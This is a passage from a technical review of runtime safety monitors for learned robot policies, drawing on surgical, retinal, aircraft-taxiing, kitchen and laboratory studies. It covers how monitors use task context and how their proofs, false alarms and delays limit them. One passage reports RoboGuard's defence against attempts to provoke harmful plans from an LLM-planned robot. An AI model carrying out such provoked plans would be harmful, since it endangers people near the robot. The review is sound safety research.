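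A second neural network was supposed to supply all three inputs from recent endoscope images. Because the phases always occur in the same order, its phase estimate could only move forward. This keeps the estimate from switching back and forth between phases, but it also means the estimate can't be corrected if it moves ahead too early.

In the cadaver tests, half the runs reached the final phase within 10.6 seconds because the images differed too much from those in training. On the live rabbits, the network's phase matched the surgeon's at only 24.6 percent of control steps, when picking one of the four phases at random would give 25 percent. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to domain shift, a mismatch between the training images and those from the endoscope in use, and note that phase recognition has similar trouble when it moves between hospitals.

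The surgeon therefore selected the phase with a keypress. The policy completed three operations while still taking its two timing inputs from the failed network. The study does not show how accurate those timing estimates were.

The policy can fail more often when it is given the wrong phase. With the correct phase, it lifted the appendix, reached the site and closed its jaw on tissue in 13 of 16 simulated runs. With phases from a network trained on demonstration videos, it did so in only 4, and trocar violations rose from 19 to 50 percent. With phases from a network trained on images from the simulator, it succeeded in 6.

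Yee and colleagues conclude that the phase input matters mainly because a wrong phase badly harms the policy's performance, not because a correct one adds information. They have good evidence for the harm. For the claim about a correct phase, they rely on an older version of the policy, which did no worse without the phase input. That version succeeded in only one or two of 16 runs either way, so the comparison is weak evidence.

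In this study, the phase guided the policy, but none of the five gates used it. A gate that blocked the current outside the cutting phase would be easy to add, but like any context-dependent gate, it would be only as reliable as its source for that context. It would be a useful safeguard if it took the phase from the surgeon's keypress. If it used the network's estimate instead, it would typically have opened within 10.6 seconds in the cadaver tests, whatever the instruments were doing.

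The surgeon is a better source but has other limits. The third operation went through four phases in 14.7 seconds, so the surgeon had less than four seconds per phase, on average, to judge the scene and press a key while watching for mistakes. Agler's list of risks includes errors that a machine carries out before anyone can intervene, and users who defer to the machine even when it is wrong.

The failure also exposes a gap in the idea of essential performance. IEC 80601-2-77 addresses the risk that information essential to surgery degrades. On a natural reading, the endoscope picture had not degraded, because it was good enough for the surgeon, even though the network could not use it.

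### What four animals can show

The study proves that a learned policy can complete this operation in a live animal under a surgeon's supervision, which one success would have been enough to show.

Four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often the policy would succeed. It completed three of them, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate of about 30 to 95 percent. Counting only the three runs in which the policy acted still leaves the rate of serious injury very uncertain. A policy that seriously injured 63 percent of its patients would still get through three runs without a serious injury about one time in twenty. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 consecutive runs without a serious injury.

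Even these calculations assume that the runs are independent and represent future operations. All the runs took place on one day with one set of equipment, and the policy was in control for 65.7 seconds in total. Yee and colleagues acknowledge the small number of animals and the single day of testing. A different endoscope, surgeon or anatomy could change the results, as the failure of the phase network suggests.

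There is even less evidence about the gates. The only automatic stop that prevented a policy run came before the policy had moved either instrument, when the surgeon could easily take over. Nobody yet knows how this system would behave if a gate stopped it partway through a cut.

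## Does knowing the context make a monitor better?

The gates on the cutting current in the rabbit study did not use the phase of the operation, so that study cannot show whether this information improves a monitor. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at the University of Virginia tested whether monitors for surgical robots detect errors better when they take account of the step under way, although people, rather than learned policies, were steering the robots.

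### Separate limits for each step

In *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019), five people new to the console of the Raven II, a surgical robot built for research, used it to move blocks into a receptacle. The task simulated removing dead tissue. The gripper drops a block if it opens wide while carrying it, and fails to release the block if it doesn't open wide enough over the receptacle, so no single limit on the gripper's angle can catch both errors.

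The team recorded ten fault-free runs and divided each into subtasks. For each subtask, they set the permitted range from the lowest to the highest gripper position and angle in those runs. During operation, the monitor estimated the current subtask from the robot's motion and raised an alarm when a value left that subtask's range.

To test the monitor, the team replayed recorded runs with corrupted commands. In 20 runs with sudden jumps in position, the monitor raised an alarm before all ten failures, an average of 1.7 seconds ahead. It also raised an alarm in seven of the ten runs without a failure. Widening the ranges by one standard deviation removed those seven false alarms, but the monitor then missed all ten failures. With faults in the gripper angle, it predicted all six dropped blocks, an average of 14.4 seconds ahead, and gave two false alarms in ten harmless runs.

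The results are promising, but the experiment was very small. The team also did not test a monitor with one set of limits for the whole task, so we can't tell how much dividing the task into subtasks helped.

### The same monitor with and without context

Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, compared neural-network monitors with and without context. In the monitor with context, one network classifies the current gesture, a short unit of motion such as pushing a needle through tissue. Its output selects an error classifier trained only on that gesture. The baseline was a single error classifier trained on all the gestures together, with no gesture labels. All the networks used motion data, such as the position of the instruments and the angle of their grippers.

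For suturing, the data came from 39 practice demonstrations on a da Vinci robot. The researchers used the videos to label 144 of the 793 gestures as erroneous, for example because the surgeon dropped the needle or needed several attempts. For block transfer, they injected 651 faults into a simulated Raven II, and 498 of these caused an error, usually a dropped block.

They report two measures of accuracy, AUC and F1. AUC is the probability that the monitor rates a random erroneous sample as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors detected, and its maximum is 1.

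| Task and monitor | AUC | F1 | Average time of detection | Errors detected early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing, no context | 0.71 | 0.72 | 221 ms before the error | 34.5% |
| Suturing, gesture from the classifier | 0.81 | 0.76 | 57 ms after | 43.8% |
| Suturing, perfect gesture boundaries | 0.83 | 0.79 | 53 ms before | 38.9% |
| Block transfer, no context | 0.74 | 0.73 | 457 ms after | 38.8% |
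| Block transfer, gesture from the classifier | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1,693 ms after | 28.3% |

Context made the monitor more accurate in both tasks. The gesture classifier was right 84 percent of the time in suturing and 95 percent of the time in block transfer, a simpler task with much more training data.

Even so, the suturing monitor was far from ready to control a robot. With perfect gesture boundaries, the best error classifiers detected 76 percent of erroneous samples but also flagged 27 percent of correct ones. Stopping the robot at every alarm would make it nearly unusable.

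### The price in time

The "reaction time" windows of 1,693 and 57 milliseconds in the abstract are delays in detecting an error, not time left to prevent it. Yasar and Alemzadeh define reaction time as the time of the error minus the time of detection, and both values are negative in their results. The paper's discussion also puts the average times within 1 to 1.5 seconds, which does not fit the block-transfer result.

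The delay arises partly because the monitor has to observe part of a gesture before it can recognise it. Context made detection in suturing 278 milliseconds later on average, and giving the monitor perfect gesture boundaries removed only 110 milliseconds of that delay. Computing time contributed very little, as the second network added only 0.2 milliseconds in suturing and 1.7 in block transfer. Part of the remaining difference may come from how the researchers measured time. They counted the first alarm within an erroneous gesture, so a monitor that raises alarms more readily can appear faster.

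The spread is also very large, about one second either way in suturing and 4.5 to 5.7 seconds in block transfer. In suturing, the monitor with context detected a larger share of errors early, although its average detection time was later. The study is therefore better evidence that context improves accuracy than for any particular delay.

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly an error leads to harm. The average added delay in block transfer, 1.2 seconds, would have used up most of the 1.7-second warning before the sudden-jump failures in the 2019 experiment, but less than a tenth of the warning before a dropped block. In real surgery, the context also changes quickly. *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (2025) reports about 270 gestures in a ten-minute section of a prostate operation, roughly one every two seconds. A monitor that is 1.7 seconds late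 may be evaluating a gesture that is almost over.

*RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for VLA policies, proposes judging each monitor together with the intervention it triggers, because an alarm is useful only while an effective intervention is still possible. By that standard, a less accurate monitor can be better if its alarm leaves enough time to brake.

### Later comparisons

More detailed context does not always help. Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, trained error detectors on suturing and on needle passing, an exercise in which the surgeon threads a needle through rings. They assumed that the monitor was always given the correct gesture. Their best network reached an F1 of 0.95 when they trained a separate model for each gesture on data from both tasks. When they trained a separate model for each gesture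 in each task, F1 fell to 0.66 for suturing and 0.47 for needle passing. A single model with no context did better than these models on every needle-passing gesture.

The likely reason is a shortage of data. The model for reaching for the needle during needle passing had only 30 examples, 11 of them erroneous. Splitting the data into more contexts leaves fewer examples per model, so it helps only if the contexts differ enough to make up for the loss.

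The definition of an error also affects these scores. Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh used later labels for the same collection of suturing demonstrations. Those labels marked 304 of 641 gestures (47 percent) as erroneous, compared with 18 percent in the 2020 study, so the two studies' F1 scores are not directly comparable.

*Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, June 2026), from the same laboratory, reports a comparison that uses video. The researchers gave a network written descriptions of surgical gestures and typical errors. On practice tasks, F1 was 0.719 for a plain image network, 0.712 with gesture descriptions, and 0.745 with descriptions of both gestures and errors. These differences are smaller than the variation between test runs, about 0.05.

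On video of real operations the gain was much larger, from 0.590 to 0.746. However, the plain network also lacked other components of the full system, so context may not account for all of the gain. An earlier network that also received gesture descriptions scored only 0.580 on the same videos, so how a network uses context may matter as much as whether it has it.

There is less evidence from outside surgery. *TIMID* (2026), a paper on detecting mistakes in videos of robots, argues that existing methods check how a robot performs an action but not when or why it does so within the task.

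### Where the context comes from

A monitor can get its context from sensors, a classifier, the program that plans the task, or a person.

A sensor is the best source of context where one is available, since a switch in a tool holder can detect that the knife is missing without interpreting an image. Simple signals can also greatly improve a classifier. In *MiDAS* (2026), a dataset from robot-assisted surgery, gesture recognition from the surgeon's hand controllers reached an F1 of 0.78 with the signal for opening and closing the gripper, and 0.47 without it.

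Classifiers can recognise contexts that no single sensor measures, but they tend to be worst at rare ones. The gesture classifier in the 2020 study recognised pushing the needle through tissue 90 percent of the time but never recognised loosening the suture, which surgeons seldom did. A large vision-language model covers more situations but can be too slow. *PATCH* (2026) tested one as a monitor for two robot arms. The model gave the correct intervention signal in 17 of 20 runs, but each check took 2.85 seconds, so the signal could arrive after contact.

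A planner that divides the job into subtasks can send the monitor the name of the one it has started. In *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, the planner also supplies success and failure conditions with each physical subtask. This context reliably records what the robot was told to do, but it doesn't show whether the robot has dropped the knife or someone has sat down at the table. *Reasoning on Call* (2026) therefore also uses camera images to predict when the robot should switch to the next subtask, and trains its network on extra examples from around those transitions.

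Elapsed time is a simple substitute for the phase, but it works only if every run takes about the same amount of time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) rejected time-varying alarm thresholds because some of its tasks, including a drawer task, varied too much in length.

A person can also supply the context, as the surgeon did by keypress when the phase network failed on the rabbits, but this requires constant attention.

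### What a wrong label does

If the kitchen arm is holding the knife but the monitor has the label "sponge", the filter correctly enforces the sponge's clearance of zero, and nothing in its calculation reveals the mistake. The proofs for Simplex and for safety filters still hold, but for the wrong constraint.

Misidentifying the context is sometimes harmless because different contexts can share the same dangers. Yasar and Alemzadeh found that their monitor could still detect some errors after misclassifying the gesture. For instance, moving an instrument out of the camera's view is an error both when passing the needle from one hand to the other and when pulling the suture through.

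More worryingly, recognition in their data sometimes got worse when something was going wrong. On average, the classifier recognised reaching for the needle 0.15 seconds early, but when the surgeon did it badly, recognition came 2.3 seconds late. For orienting the needle, the delay grew from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds. Several other gestures showed no such effect, and the exact figures for these two are uncertain because neither was common. But the pattern is plausible, because a botched gesture looks less like the typical examples the classifier learned from. A context monitor's accuracy on normal runs may therefore overstate its accuracy during errors.

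### A context nobody had labelled

A classifier can choose only among the contexts its designers listed, and an unlisted context can matter, as it can in aircraft taxiing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a wing camera. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of about 4,000 simulated runs under varied conditions.

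The network consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, and did badly on clear afternoons because the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Retraining on images from the whole day reduced departures from the runway to as little as 0.6 percent.

Collins Aerospace used this kind of weakness to test a runtime monitor. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes two networks that were deliberately trained badly. One had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon, while the other had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon.

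The monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without needing to recognise the time of day. They used satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relied on whichever estimate had the highest confidence. If the predicted position was too far from the centreline, the system commanded the aircraft to slow down or stop. In both demonstrations, it intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

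This approach works because the unlisted context, time of day, affected the network but did not change the constraint, since the edge of the runway is in the same place at noon and at four o'clock. When the context changes the constraint itself, as when a knife replaces the sponge, measuring the distance more reliably is not enough.

### Acting on an uncertain label

Suppose a classifier gives a 95 percent probability that the kitchen arm is holding a sponge, which requires no clearance, and a 5 percent probability that it is holding a knife, which requires half a metre. The simplest policy is to accept the most likely label. The robot then works at full efficiency, but if the probabilities are accurate, it applies the wrong limit in one of every twenty such cases.

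Averaging the limits gives a clearance of 2.5 centimetres, which is unnecessary for the sponge and much too small for the knife. A monitor could instead weight the possible harm in each context by its probability, but it would need trustworthy probabilities. A useful standard comes from *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), in which a cautious monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor would.

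The safest choice for the knife is to apply the strictest constraint among all plausible contexts. If C is the set of contexts that the monitor cannot rule out, then

d_min = max over c in C of d_min(c)

which is half a metre as long as C includes the knife. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applies this idea to simulated driving, where the context includes traffic density and how aggressively others drive. The system sizes the set of plausible contexts so that it would have contained the true one in a chosen share of past episodes. It accepts an action only if the predicted clearance is sufficient for every context in the set, and otherwise uses a conservative fallback. The method reduced collisions substantially. But it treats the context as constant throughout an episode, whereas a robot can change tools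 in the middle of a task.

The drawback is that a poor classifier makes the monitor behave much like one with a single fixed limit. If the monitor can rarely rule out a knife because of bad lighting, it applies the half-metre clearance most of the time. Some constraints also have no strictest version. A gripper must stay closed while carrying a block and open to release it, so a monitor that cannot identify the current step cannot satisfy both requirements.

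Slowing down can give the monitor time to resolve the uncertainty. Cofer gives this as one reason for the taxiing system's "slow" command, which also shortens the stopping distance. The robot loses some time, and the uncertainty remains if the view does not improve. Asking a person can settle cases that the cameras cannot, but the robot must be able to wait safely for the answer.

Designers could also run monitors with and without context side by side, and intervene when either raises an alarm. This would detect each error as early as the faster monitor does, but it would also include the false alarms of both. In the suturing study, the two kinds of error classifier flagged about 27 and 29 percent of correct samples. If their mistakes were independent, the combination would flag 48 percent. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to about 8 percent, but would detect only about 55 percent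 of erroneous samples, and never sooner than the slower monitor.

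## How should constraints that change with context be written down?

A monitor can use a context label only after someone has written down which constraints it implies. For the kitchen arm, the label "knife" has to map to a clearance, a speed limit and perhaps a rule about where the blade may point. Engineers can write these constraints as a table with one row per phase, formulas in temporal logic, ranges measured in demonstrations, or ordinary sentences that software translates into checks.

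### A contract for each phase

*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains a table of this kind for a simulated operation in which a needle enters the eye to inject beneath the retina. The learned policy always outputs five numbers, three for movement and two for rotation, and needs all five to aim the needle. Once the system has accepted the needle's line, the needle may only advance along it.

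For each phase, an action contract turns the network's output b into a permitted action a:

a = μ × clip(b, ℓ, u)

The clip function limits each of the five numbers to the range from ℓ to u. The mask μ then multiplies each number by 1 or 0, and a 0 switches that movement off. A decoder converts the result into a physical movement. After aiming, the decoder treats the one remaining number as progress along the locked line.

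| Phase | Movements allowed | Limit per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-aim | All five | 500 µm or 2° at full output |
| Guarded entry | Forward along the line | At least a set minimum, at most 500 µm |
| Insertion | Forward along the line | At most 150 µm, less within 100 µm of the target, none in the last 35 µm |

Suppose the network proposes 300 µm forward, 50 µm sideways and one degree of tilt. During pre-aim, the robot carries out all three movements. During guarded entry, it carries out only the forward movement, and during insertion the contract reduces that movement to 150 µm or less.

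The researchers tested the system on three sets of 500 simulated eye geometries. A run counted as complete if the needle reached the insertion phase without a serious violation and on a line within 25 µm of the planned entry point. The full system completed 94.27 percent of runs. A policy that had a single set of outputs for the whole operation, and had also trained on corrections of its own mistakes, completed 12.27 percent.

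Those two systems differ in several ways, so a better test is to add the contract and decoder to the second policy without changing its network. This raised completion from 12.27 to 90.47 percent and cut the share of runs with a serious violation from 3.27 percent to zero. In a separate family of matched variants, removing the phase structure cut completion from 99.73 to 24.40 percent, but doing so also changed the actions the network learned to imitate. Completion is a fairly lenient measure. The full system finished within 35 µm of the target in only 64.40 percent of runs, about the same as the second policy with the contract.

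Part of the gain seems to come from the minimum forward movement that the contract sets during guarded entry, which advances the needle even if the policy outputs a stop command. Without the contract, the second policy reached guarded entry in 90.47 percent of runs but went on to insertion in only 15.53 percent. With it, every run that reached guarded entry was completed.

A wrong phase label is dangerous because a contract with a minimum forward movement would then make the robot push the needle forward at the wrong time. In the simulation, the task's own program supplied the phase, so the label was always right. The simulator also left out tissue, sensing errors and the robot's dynamics. On the live rabbits, the network that estimated the phase did no better than chance.

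A table makes mistakes easy to trace. You et al. logged every stage between the network's output and the final command, and could exactly reproduce all 96,350 commands in a test. They then simulated 2,496 faults, each of which broke one rule. They could identify the broken rule from the full log every time, but from the final action alone in 44.2 percent of cases.

### Rules in temporal logic

A table suits a procedure whose steps come in a fixed order. In a kitchen, people come and go at any time, and temporal logic handles such events better. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at each step. Let "near" mean that a person is within reach of the blade, and "covered" that the blade is in a sheath. The rule "while a person is within reach, the blade stays covered" is then

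G(near → covered)

G means "at every step", as it did for shields, and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second".

The formula is flawed because if someone steps within reach while the blade is bare, the robot breaks the rule before it can react. A shield computed from this formula, using a model in which people can appear anywhere, would therefore never let the robot uncover the blade.

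One repair is to make the rule apply earlier. If the sheath takes half a second to close and people walk at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to start covering the blade when a person is still 0.8 m out of reach. Another is to state what the robot must do if someone does get close:

G((near and not covered) → (still W covered))

W means the first statement stays true until the second becomes true, or forever if the second never does. If a person is near a bare blade, the arm must stay still until the sheath has closed. The robot can obey this rule whatever the person does, but the person can still walk into the motionless blade.

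Temporal logic is also useful for judging recorded runs. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the SafeVLA-Bench benchmark used it to check robot policies in simulation. Policies that succeeded at more than 90 percent of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

The weakness of this approach is in its true-or-false statements. The logic is exact, but a sensor or a network has to determine whether "near" and "covered" are true. The statements also discard quantities that matter, so a hand at the edge of the blade's reach and a hand touching the blade both count as "near".

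### Limits taken from demonstrations

Engineers can measure limits instead of writing them. The Virginia group, for example, took the permitted gripper ranges for each surgical subtask from fault-free runs. But demonstrations record what people usually did, so the measured limits may be stricter or looser than safety requires. If everyone who demonstrated the kitchen task worked at a large table, the knife may never have come within 0.8 m of a person, and the measured limit will stop the robot from working at a small table. If a skilled cook often passed the blade 5 cm from a helper's hand, the limit will allow the robot to do the same.

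Small samples cause false alarms as well. If the limit is the smallest clearance seen in ten safe runs, an eleventh safe run of the same kind has a one in eleven chance of falling below it and triggering an alarm. With ten independent limits of this sort, the chance of at least one false alarm per run is 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or about 61 percent. More demonstrations make false alarms less frequent, but they do not show which unusual movements are dangerous, because safe runs contain no accidents.

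The retinal study offers some indirect evidence. Its simplest policy received the phase as an input and had to learn what each phase permitted from demonstrations alone. It completed 1.20 percent of runs and committed a serious violation in 16.27 percent. Because this result comes from a policy rather than a monitor with measured limits, it shows only that receiving the phase as an input was not enough for this network to learn the phase's constraints.

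### Translating sentences into formulas

People usually write safety rules as sentences. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system called RoboGuard that translates them into temporal logic while the robot works. The robot in their experiments was a wheeled vehicle, and a large language model planned its tasks. RoboGuard works as follows:

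1. Before the robot starts, its designer supplies general rules and a list of the commands the robot can execute. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A separate language model applies each rule to the map, reasoning step by step, and writes a temporal-logic formula for it. The software joins these into a single safety formula.
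3. The software converts the proposed plan into a sequence of logical statements and checks it against the safety formula. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot may execute it. If not, the safety formula replaces the plan.

The paper proves that the resulting plan always satisfies the safety formula. But no component checks whether the formula captures what the designer meant, so the proof covers only the last step. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of attempts to provoke harmful plans from 92.3 to 2.3 percent and did not interfere with any of the safe tasks.

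The remaining failures came from the translation. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the model wrote formulas without reasoning first, the failure rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent in one set of tests.

RoboGuard also checks plans rather than motions. It can forbid a command to go to a region, but it does not control how fast a blade moves on the way there. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this type of logic may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, and that a badly wrong map would cause failures.

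### Translating laboratory rules into monitors

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, translated rules from laboratory manuals into monitors that check individual actions. One rule concerns hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite". A language model converts it into a form with six fields:

- type of rule: chemical incompatibility
- substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
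- actions covered: pouring, transferring and mixing
- condition: the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- severity: high
- response: block the action

A compiler validates the form and selects a matching check from a prewritten library. During operation, the monitor compares each proposed action with the recorded contents, volume and temperature of the containers, without calling a language model.

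To train and test the translator, the team collected 203 rules and paraphrased them to make 812 examples. Five annotators reviewed each example, but they did not review the new translations that the system would use in a laboratory. The compiler can reject a badly formed translation but may accept a well-formed one that is wrong. On rules from unfamiliar sources, only 23.1 percent of the translated conditions exactly matched the annotators' versions. The translator was much better at identifying which actions a rule covered (F1 of 0.794), which is often enough to select the right prewritten check.

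The paper reports several tests of the finished monitors, all in simulation, and it is easy to misread them.

| Test | Result | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic translator compared with the full one | Unsafe events in 39.5% and 23.8% of episodes | The safety layer's own log |
| Fourteen laboratory tasks with the layer on | 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode | The safety layer's own log |
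| Pouring, without the layer and with it | 2.8 and 0.6 violations per episode | The monitors' checker, run afterwards |
| 70 scripted hazards | 41 caught | The known outcome of each scenario |

The abstract's drop from 39.5 to 23.8 percent compares two translators, not a robot with and without a monitor. In the fourteen tasks, the layer changed at most 0.5 percent of actions and did not reduce the success rate, but it could log only the violations that its own rules could detect. There is no violation count for the policy alone, because nothing logged violations when the layer was off.

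The pouring test compares runs with and without the layer. Yang and colleagues describe its scorer as independent of the layer, but according to their appendix, it was the same compiled-monitor checker that the layer uses, applied to recordings of the runs. The scorer is independent in that it works with the layer off, but if a translated rule was missing or wrong, the scorer and the layer would miss the same violations.

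Most of the improvement in pouring may have come from fixed limits rather than translated rules. A filter that enforced only fixed limits on workspace, joint position and speed reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.9.

The scripted hazards are the most informative test because the correct answers were known in advance. Monitors built from the annotators' own translations caught 54 of the 70 hazards, while those built from automatic translations caught 41. Better translation would close that gap, but it would not help with the 16 hazards that the annotators' monitors missed, which needed checks that the library did not contain, such as tracking the heat released by a reaction.

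### Leaving the rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model consults when it judges an action. The rules are not translated into formulas, so the model has to interpret each one as well as apply it. Google DeepMind has worked on generating such lists automatically and has developed the ASIMOV benchmarks, which measure how well models understand physical safety.

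*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow written limits on a robot's abilities. One limit allows 10 kg per arm, requires both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and forbids lifting anything heavier. The model sees a picture and must point to the objects the robot may lift. Human raters had marked the forbidden objects beforehand, so the scoring did not depend on the models' interpretation of the rules.

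The leading models of September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They were far better at identifying risks in written scenarios, where the three best averaged 92.3 percent. The rules about weight are simple, but it was hard to judge from a picture whether they applied.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer model, plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a VLA policy. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that also tests whether such a model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

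These results make language models more plausible as a source of context-dependent limits, but a model that applies its own reading of a sentence offers no equivalent of RoboGuard's proof. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which the model reasons about safety and low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, take over when needed. (A learned filter can also take a constraint directly as a sentence or an image.)

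### When the limit changes under a moving arm

However engineers write a constraint, it can change while the arm is working. Suppose the kitchen arm must stay 0.1 m from a person sitting alone, but 0.3 m from everyone when two people share the table, because they may reach across to each other. The arm is working 0.2 m from the first person when a second sits down. The safety margin φ drops from 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 m to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 m, so the robot violates the constraint even though it has not moved.

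The proofs for Simplex and safety filters assume a safe starting state, so they no longer apply. A control barrier function still gives a useful command. With h = −0.1 m and α = 2 per second, the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh requires the arm to retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster. If it retreats at exactly the required rate, the violation shrinks to about 1.4 cm after one second. During that time, however, the person is closer to the arm than the rules allow, and the arm may have an obstacle behind it.

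The best remedy is to anticipate the change. Suppose the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and can retreat at 0.25 m/s. If the second person could sit down in T seconds, the arm's distance from the first person must already be at least

0.3 − 0.25 × (T − 0.1) metres

or 0.1 m, whichever is greater. (In the last 0.1 seconds the requirement stays at 0.3 m.) The arm can therefore work at 0.1 m until the change is 0.9 seconds away. It must be at 0.2 m with half a second left. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the monitor has to start tightening the limit when the second person is 1.44 m from the chair.

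Anticipating violations requires predicting who might do what, and false predictions waste working time. But waiting for a violation also has drawbacks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that temporal-logic guards stop the task when they intervene, and that they struggle with household hazards that develop as the surroundings change. It proposes giving the robot stored skills for dealing with such hazards before they become dangerous.

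Designers can also tighten a limit gradually. If the required distance grows steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 m over one second, the arm can satisfy the formula throughout without retreating faster than 0.2 m/s. This makes sense only if the danger also grows gradually. Here the second person is already at the table during that second, so the gradual limit prevents a violation of the formula without reducing the hazard.

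The retinal needle is a better case for gradual tightening, because the risk of going too deep increases as the needle nears the target. A full 150 µm step taken 100 µm from the target would overshoot by 50 µm. The system therefore starts to reduce forward movement 100 µm from the target and stops it at 35 µm.

If the robot itself causes the context to change, as when it picks up a knife, a transition rule can prevent a violation. The retinal system, for example, begins guarded entry only when the needle is within 250 µm of its waypoint, its aim is within 1.5 degrees, and its line passes within 25 µm of the entry point.

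Relaxing a limit is less urgent than tightening one, so it can wait for stronger evidence. Hansen and Xu report that their model stops a humanoid robot when a person is near and lets it resume only once the area is clear. But the same model's estimate of when a key event occurs in a video is off by 0.96 seconds on average. A delay that long in noticing a person would add about 2.5 m to the separation distance at the packing bench.

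### Unknown contexts and conflicting rules

Every set of rules needs a default for situations it does not cover, and that default can be permissive without anyone having chosen it. In a RoboGuard experiment, the system generated no constraints at first because the map was empty. It added a rule against approaching a person only after the robot had found someone. That default is reasonable for a slow vehicle exploring a building, but a robot holding a knife should not assume nobody is there because its map is empty.

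LabGuard has a similar gap. Its compiler rejects a translation that fails validation, so the monitor does not enforce the rule. Blocking the actions the original sentence might cover by default, until a person corrects the translation, would be safer.

When the context is unknown, the strictest known limit is a good default for clearance or speed. But some constraints, such as those on a gripper's opening, have no strictest version, so the table needs a separate row for an "unknown" context. For the kitchen arm, that row might allow slow movement away from people, forbid picking up any new tool, and require the robot to ask a person what is going on.

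When several rules apply at once, the monitor can again apply the strictest limit of each kind, but rules of different kinds may need a ranking. RoboGuard ranks its safety formula above the plan, so the formula overrides the user's request whenever the two conflict. Within the formula, it joins the rules with "and", which gives privacy the same rank as preventing injury. If two of these rules contradict each other, no plan can satisfy the formula.

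The planning method that Ravichandran and colleagues adapted can handle many ranked rules, though their system uses only two levels. A designer could rank preventing injury first, then preventing damage to equipment, then completing the task. The designer has to set this ranking before a conflict arises, because there is no time to decide it while the arm is moving. Even with a ranking, some pairs of constraints leave the robot with no acceptable action.

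### Who may loosen a limit

Loosening a limit by mistake can injure someone, whereas tightening one by mistake usually just wastes time. It is therefore reasonable to let any sensor, model or bystander tighten a limit, but only a few trusted sources relax it.

RoboGuard follows part of this principle. The designer writes the general rules in advance, and the language model that turns them into formulas is never given the user's request, so the request cannot cause it to drop a constraint. However, if the robot's vision system fails to detect a person, that person is missing from the map and the rule that protects them disappears.

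Letting a model decide when the area is clear also lets it loosen a limit. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates Gemini Robotics ER 2, describes an earlier version of the function that stops work when people approach. It warns that the function "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In an industrial installation, a separate laser scanner could keep the robot stopped until the scanner also detected no one, even if the model had already judged the area clear.

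Some permissions do not depend on what the robot can perceive. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that passing Google DeepMind's newer benchmark does not determine what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A model may correctly recognise that a packer is wearing cut-resistant gloves and that a smaller clearance would be harmless. But ISO 10218 requires the integrator to assess that risk, so the robot should use the smaller clearance only if the integrator has already approved it for packers wearing these gloves.

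## How can a geometric filter protect a policy that reports no state?

A monitor needs measurements to enforce even a correctly written constraint, and a VLA policy does not supply them. At each step, the policy typically outputs seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. None of them identifies an obstacle, a distance or the phase of the task.

A barrier filter limits how fast the margin h between the robot and a hazard may shrink, so it needs the position and shape of both. The joint sensors and the arm's known dimensions describe the robot, but the policy's output doesn't describe the hazard. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) takes obstacle positions from a simulator and acknowledges that this departs from a central reason for using VLA policies,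 that they can act on raw observations without an explicit state. In a real kitchen, a second perception system has to supply the hazard's position and shape.

### From a picture to a constraint

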